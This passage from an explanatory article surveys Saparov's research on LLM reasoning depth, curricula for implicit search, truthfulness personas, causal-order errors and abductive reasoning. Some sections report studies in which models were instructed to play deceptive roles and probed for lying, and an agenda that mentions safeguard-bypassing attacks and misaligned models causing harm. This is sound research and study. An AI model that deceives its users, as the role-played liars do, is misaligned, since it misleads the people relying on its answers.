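Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured how often such hard cases occur in real data. In a large graph of facts from Wikidata, and in a pool of 24 other graphs from science and software, 99% of questions need a lookahead of 100 or less, which would put nearly all of them within the models' range. In NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and a quarter run to more than 32, which is where accuracy on the English problems collapsed. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that most real cases are within reach.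 However, they used the number of lines in place of lookahead, and a mathematician who knows the standard methods may not need to search 16 steps ahead to write a 16-line proof.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight newer models on ProLong, a similar task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a logic program. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate on proofs up to depth 16 but fell to 67 per cent at depth 20. Most of the others approached chance beyond depth 10.

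ProLong has no wrong branches, so it measures how well a model follows a long proof but provides little evidence about lookahead. The programs also get longer with depth, from about 2,500 tokens at depth 10 to 62,000 at depth 22. When the researchers separated the effects of length and depth for four open models, both reduced performance by similar amounts. Most models were limited to 64,000 output tokens, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might raise the scores.

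Training on such problems can raise the limit. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters still solved 40 per cent of logic problems at depth 28 after reinforcement learning on problems of that type. Of six leading models tested without such training, only one, with 397 billion parameters, did as well.

### A curriculum for implicit search

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, tried the remedy that the 2024 paper had suggested. They took pretrained models and trained them further on English proof problems from a modified DeepRD generator. The models had to give the next step immediately, so all the searching had to be implicit. The curriculum worked like this:

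1. At first, the model sees only problems with lookaheads from 1 up to a small number, the step size.
2. When it gets 98 per cent of the latest 800 problems right, the maximum lookahead rises by the step size. Easier problems stay in the mix so that the model doesn't forget them.
3. The stock of invented words grows at the same time. With a maximum lookahead of L, the deepest problems have two branches of L statements each plus the start, so they need 2L + 1 words.

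The main test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with about 0.6 billion parameters. For maximum lookaheads up to 128, it reached 98 per cent accuracy with or without the curriculum, although training without it took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. At a maximum lookahead of 256, the model again reached 98 per cent with the curriculum, but without it stalled at about 45 per cent, no better than guessing between two branches. Curriculum steps of 8 or 16 worked, but with steps of 64 the model got stuck at a lookahead of 128.

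Model size now made a difference. Huang and colleagues trained four models from the Pythia family, which have the same training data and differ mainly in size. After the same amount of computation (10²¹ operations), they reached lookaheads of 9, 44, 58 and 94, in order of size.

This qualifies the 2024 finding that scale doesn't help, but the two studies differ in more than the curriculum. The earlier networks started from random weights, and without pretraining, Qwen3-0.6B needed about 117 times as much computation to reach a lookahead of 35. The deepest problems in the new study also had only two branches, and progress was slower with three or four. Since Huang and colleagues didn't train the Pythia models without a curriculum, it is unclear how much of the benefit of size depends on having one.

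Progress slowed as training went on. The researchers described it with a saturating exponential:

L(C) = L_max · (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ))

Here L is the lookahead reached after an amount of computation C. The constants C₀ and k determine how quickly L rises, and L_max is a ceiling that the curve approaches but never reaches. When C equals C₀, the model is about 63 per cent of the way to L_max. Pythia-1.4B has a fitted ceiling of 82 and reached a lookahead of 75. The last five steps took about 42 per cent of its total computation.

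| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling | 95% interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 46 | 51 | 49–57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75 | 82 | 78–83 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 133 | 235 | 175–315 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 | 304–404 |

The ceilings are extrapolations, since no model reached its own. The researchers compared the saturating curve with a power law, which slows down but has no ceiling, by fitting both to the first 70 per cent of each run and predicting the rest. The saturating curve predicted the reached lookahead better in all four runs. In a stricter test, based on how long each stage took, it did better in three runs and tied for Pythia-2.8B. That model had covered only about 57 per cent of the distance to its estimated ceiling of 235, so this is the least certain of the three Pythia estimates. The ceilings also depend on the training method, and Qwen3-0.6B has a higher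 one than any Pythia model in the table, including some several times its size.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the training improved other kinds of reasoning. They trained the larger Qwen3-1.7B up to a lookahead of 48 and compared it with a copy given the same amount of training without a curriculum. The curriculum model scored higher on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was on a version of ProofWriter, the dataset used to test Saparov's thesis system, where the curriculum model scored 54.9 per cent and the other copy 40.6.

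Each of these scores comes from a single training run, and the significance tests account only for the choice of questions, so a second run might give different results. On the same version of ProofWriter, the curriculum model had scored 41.1, 33.6 and 39.3 per cent at earlier stages, which doesn't look like steady improvement. The original Qwen3-1.7B also beat the curriculum model on four of the 14 benchmarks, and a copy trained only on general instructions beat it on six. The evidence that a curriculum is better than the same problems in no particular order is therefore stronger than the evidence that such training is worth doing for its wider benefits. The benchmarks also excluded chains of thought, so they did not test whether better implicit search makes written reasoning shorter, the main practical benefit the researchers hope for.

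AI nevertheless solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. A limit on implicit search applies to a single pass through the network, but a model that writes out its reasoning can save intermediate results, abandon a bad branch and continue for thousands of steps. With tools, it can also use a short program to search a graph and a proof checker to find mistakes. A short lookahead may therefore slow the model down without preventing it from finding the answer.

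## Truthfulness, hallucination and the alignment research agenda

A model that searches and deduces perfectly can still give a false answer if it starts from a false belief. LLMs learn from text that contains many falsehoods, and they can also draw false conclusions from accurate text. Saparov has worked on both problems since 2023, and this work is the part of his research closest to AI safety.

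### The persona hypothesis

Other researchers had found that an LLM's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, often indicate whether a statement is true. This was surprising because nobody marks which statements in the training text are true, so a model might be expected just to repeat the most common claim. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed an explanation. The paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2024. Nitish Joshi and Javier Rando are joint first authors, followed by Saparov, Najoung Kim and He He, Saparov's postdoctoral adviser.

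In their explanation, text comes from sources called agents, and a persona is what a group of similar agents share. For example, a newspaper and a health agency write about different things, but they may share a formal style and agree on many facts. Conspiracy sites have other features in common. A persona gives rise to agents with probability p(agent | persona), and each agent produces text with probability p(text | agent). A model that infers the persona behind a passage can predict the rest of it better. It can also carry truthfulness from one subject to another, but only if truthful sources have features in common.

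"Untruthful" here means plausible falsehoods that occur in the training text, such as popular misconceptions. The researchers excluded hallucinations, which they describe as fabrications with no basis in that text.

In the first experiment, Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a language model, questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful before Alpaca began writing it. The probe's F1 score rose as the model read more of the question, peaking at about 65 per cent, and was at chance on the instruction that came before every question. This fits the hypothesis, but a probe that only recognised trick questions could score as well. Joshi and colleagues thought the signal probably came from the question's style or from false assumptions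 in it.

They then trained Alpaca further on truthful or untruthful answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other copies on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to check whether training on any questions would help. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
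|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The test questions had no factual connection to the training questions, so the model can't have learned the answers from them. Truthfulness also improved when the researchers held out whole categories, such as conspiracies and superstitions. Training on a quarter of the questions worked about as well as training on all of them. However, "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, so a model could raise its score by learning to object. On the separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score by 5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 10 points either way, while untruthful training lowered it by 23 points. So there is better evidence that untruthfulness spreads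 to a new test than that truthfulness does.

Neither experiment shows that personas in the training text caused the effect. To test that, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on invented arithmetic. They gave each operator two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and randomly chose one as the true meaning. Each equation began with a symbol for the agent that produced it. In one version of the data, truthful agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80 per cent of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20 per cent. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of truthful agents existed.

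For some agents, the training data included only three of the four operators, and the researchers tested the network's predictions on the fourth. When the data contained personas, the network favoured the true answer for a consistently truthful agent and the false answer for a consistently untruthful one. Without personas, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it favoured the false answer even for the most truthful agent.

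Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the network's last layer, regardless of which kind of agent appeared in the equation. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one. If LLMs work the same way, truthful training would only have to change which answer they select, which would explain why a small amount of it was enough.

The arithmetic experiment differs greatly from the setting of a real LLM, though. Each agent was labeled with a symbol, whereas an LLM has to infer who is speaking from the text. And since the "true" meanings were arbitrary, the network learned which agents agreed with each other rather than what is true. Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know which features define a truthful persona in a real model, or whether those features are superficial.

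### Later tests

The closest later test comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They dropped the idea of shared style and kept only the assumption that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Their small transformers read pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. If a fraction ρ of the pairs is true and there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is reduces the prediction loss on the second answer by

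H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The gain is largest when half the pairs are true. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but they began to represent whether the first statement was true only after about 7,500. They then became less confident of the memorised fact in the second statement. All the statements had the same form, so a model can learn to separate true from false without stylistic cues.

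A pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, showed a similar sensitivity. It assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability when the question followed two false statements instead of two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for clustering in real text and found that two "false" events occurred in the same news article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence about truthful and untruthful sources, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a deal fell through would count as "false".

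Other researchers have used personas to detect deception. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) instructed two small Llama models to play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The average activations for the deceptive roles separated cleanly from those for the honest roles. Probes restricted to the main directions of difference usually transferred better to new datasets than probes on the full activations. The study builds on the persona hypothesis more than it tests it, because the models were told which roles to play.

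*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that when lies and honest answers used the same words, the main persona directions were no better than random ones at telling them apart in Llama and Qwen models. Results were borderline in Gemma, and one direction did better than random in Mistral. For lies about what a model knows, these directions responded more to wording than to lying. This strengthens the worry that part of what looks like a truthful persona is style, though it doesn't refute the claim that models infer the kind of source behind a text.

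### Mistaking sequence for cause

Unlike the persona experiments, which concern falsehoods already in the text, the causal inference study by Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) concerns false conclusions that models draw themselves. The models infer that one event caused another because it was mentioned first or happened first.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on text that always named the earlier event first ("event 1 preceded event 2"). It chose the right causal relation for 92.6 per cent of test pairs worded in the same order ("event 1 causes event 2") but only 1.9 per cent of pairs worded in the reverse order ("event 2 is caused by event 1"). Larger models also followed the order of mention, but rewording as little as 10 per cent of the training data reduced the problem.

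Models treated earlier events as causes more often as their size increased, up to 70 billion parameters. They did so less often when the researchers added statements about which events did and did not cause others, even for pairs of events those statements didn't cover. The 7-billion-parameter model identified the cause 28.7 per cent of the time from statements that one event would not have happened without another, below the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing.

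Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may do much better. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) still found newer models drawing causal conclusions from a product's branding when the data supported the opposite conclusion, and mistaking random variation for a real effect. These were two illustrative cases, so they show that the errors persisted but not how common they were.

### The Foundational Challenges agenda

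In April 2024, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues published *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, which sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the size of a thesis. They wrote it mainly for researchers new to the field. They call a system aligned if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned system can still be unsafe, for example because it isn't capable enough to do what its developer wants.

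The 18 challenges fall into three groups:

- **Scientific understanding of LLMs** has seven, including how to estimate a model's capabilities, how models reason, and what new risks arise when they act as agents.
- **Development and deployment methods** has six, among them the limits of fine-tuning, unreliable evaluations, and attacks that bypass a model's safeguards.
- **Sociotechnical challenges** has five: whose values to build in, misuse, trustworthiness, economic disruption and governance.

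Saparov is second of 42 authors and one of 14 whose names carry an asterisk for "major contribution". The asterisk doesn't show who wrote which parts. Saparov's contribution was most likely to the section on reasoning, which repeatedly cites Saparov's earlier tests, but this is only an inference. In a post announcing the agenda, David Krueger and Usman Anwar credited Anwar with conceiving and leading the project. They added that the post might not reflect the other authors' views.

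In the agenda, Anwar and colleagues write that poor reasoning in unfamiliar situations may lead a model to do something unsafe by mistake, while strong reasoning may make a misaligned model better at causing harm. They described even the largest LLMs of the time as deficient at reasoning in many ways, and asked whether larger models or better training would fix this. Better training has since fixed a good deal of it, though Rameshkumar and colleagues found that reasoning models still fail when the required lookahead is large.

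Later work has also qualified the agenda's account of what transformers can compute. The agenda stated that a single pass isn't enough for a transformer even to check whether a path connects two points in a graph. That theoretical limit applies to graphs of unlimited size. The small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* did learn to find paths on graphs of limited size, but they had trouble as the graphs grew. The agenda had separately warned that a transformer may be unable to learn a procedure it could in principle carry out, which describes this trouble.

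It is less clear whether scale helps, because the 2024 search experiments and the 2026 curriculum experiments gave conflicting evidence. The agenda also noted that most reasoning research covered deduction, and it called for more work on induction, abduction and social reasoning. Saparov has since worked on all three. His study with Yunxin Sun covers induction and abduction, and dblp lists a 2025 paper with Nathaniel Getachew on how well models understand people's mental states.

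### Occam's razor

Many hypotheses can explain the same observations. Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, the simplest one is best. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether LLMs find the simplest hypothesis.

A program builds each problem in four steps:

1. It creates a tree of invented categories with their members and properties, much like the ontologies in PrOntoQA.
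2. It hides some of the facts. These may be a property ("all cats are cute"), a membership ("Amy is a cat") or a relation between categories ("all cats are felines").
3. It generates observations that the hidden facts would explain, such as several cats being cute.
4. It turns the remaining facts and the observations into English, using invented category names in place of real ones.

The model has to propose hypotheses that explain all the observations. Weak accuracy counts any set that does so, and strong accuracy requires exactly the hidden facts. A third measure scores the quality of a set of hypotheses, H, against the hidden facts, H*:

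q(H) = (average number of uses per hypothesis in H) / (average number of uses per hypothesis in H*)

Each appearance of a hypothesis in a proof of an observation counts as one use, and a set of hypotheses that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. In the paper's example, three hidden facts, including "all rodents are mammals", are each used three times, so their average is 3. A model that instead proposes separate rules for rats and squirrels, plus an unnecessary rule about cats, has five hypotheses and ten uses. Its average is 2, and its score is 2/3.

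With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, every model had weak and strong accuracy above 80 per cent. Accuracy fell as the trees grew taller, and fell faster with several hidden facts. In the main comparison for that setting, every model's accuracy except GPT-4o's dropped from above 80 per cent to below 50 when the height rose from 1 to 2, although the average number of hidden facts only rose from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, the models still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time but almost never found the simplest explanation.

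OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than Llama 3 70B at every height. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on the smaller trees, but their strong accuracy was lower and fell sooner as height increased. Solved examples of the same height helped somewhat on the taller trees, while simpler examples made no significant difference. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on these problems raised its strong accuracy by 11 points at height 1 but only 1.5 at height 4.

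The first version, from September 2025, was titled "Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor". The title is now phrased as a question, but the conclusion still supports the original wording by stating that current LLMs can't produce hypotheses that "match human-level parsimony". The comparison with people is the weakest part of that claim, because the main results compare the models' hypotheses with the hidden facts, not with people's answers to the same problems.

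### Hallucination and views on risk

Saparov writes on the Purdue project page that overgeneralisation in inductive reasoning can explain some hallucinations. A model that has read about many cases that share a pattern might apply it to a case where it doesn't hold and state the result as fact. The causal study fits this explanation well, since its models treated what came earlier as the cause.

The Occam's razor study provides less support. Common errors included restating an observation as its own explanation and adding unnecessary hypotheses, which are failures to generalise enough. Some models got a rule backwards ("all mammals are cats") or brought in invented entities, but these entities usually came from the solved examples in the prompt. The quality measure can also miss overgeneralisation. If the hidden fact is "all cats are cute", the broader "all mammals are cute" explains the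 same observations and gets the same score of 1, so only strong accuracy would count it as wrong.

The project page also sets the goal of building systems that resist hallucination and can verify the soundness of their own reasoning. PrOntoQA used an external checker that worked only in a tiny language. The Foundational Challenges agenda lists two obstacles to wider verification, which are that a model's written reasoning may be misleading and that formal reasoning doesn't apply to many tasks. Verification would also catch only some hallucinations, because a model that has wrongly concluded that all mammals are cute can still make valid deductions from that rule.

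Little is on public record about Saparov's views on AI risk or governance, and there seems to be no statement by Saparov alone on regulation or on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The project page cites organisations' existing use of LLMs in college admissions, hiring, student evaluation and banking as a practical reason for studying models' mistakes. The abstract for the 2025 Purdue talk also mentions the risks of future LLMs. The agenda has a long section on governance, but it has 42 authors, so it can't show what Saparov personally thinks about issues such as licensing AI developers.
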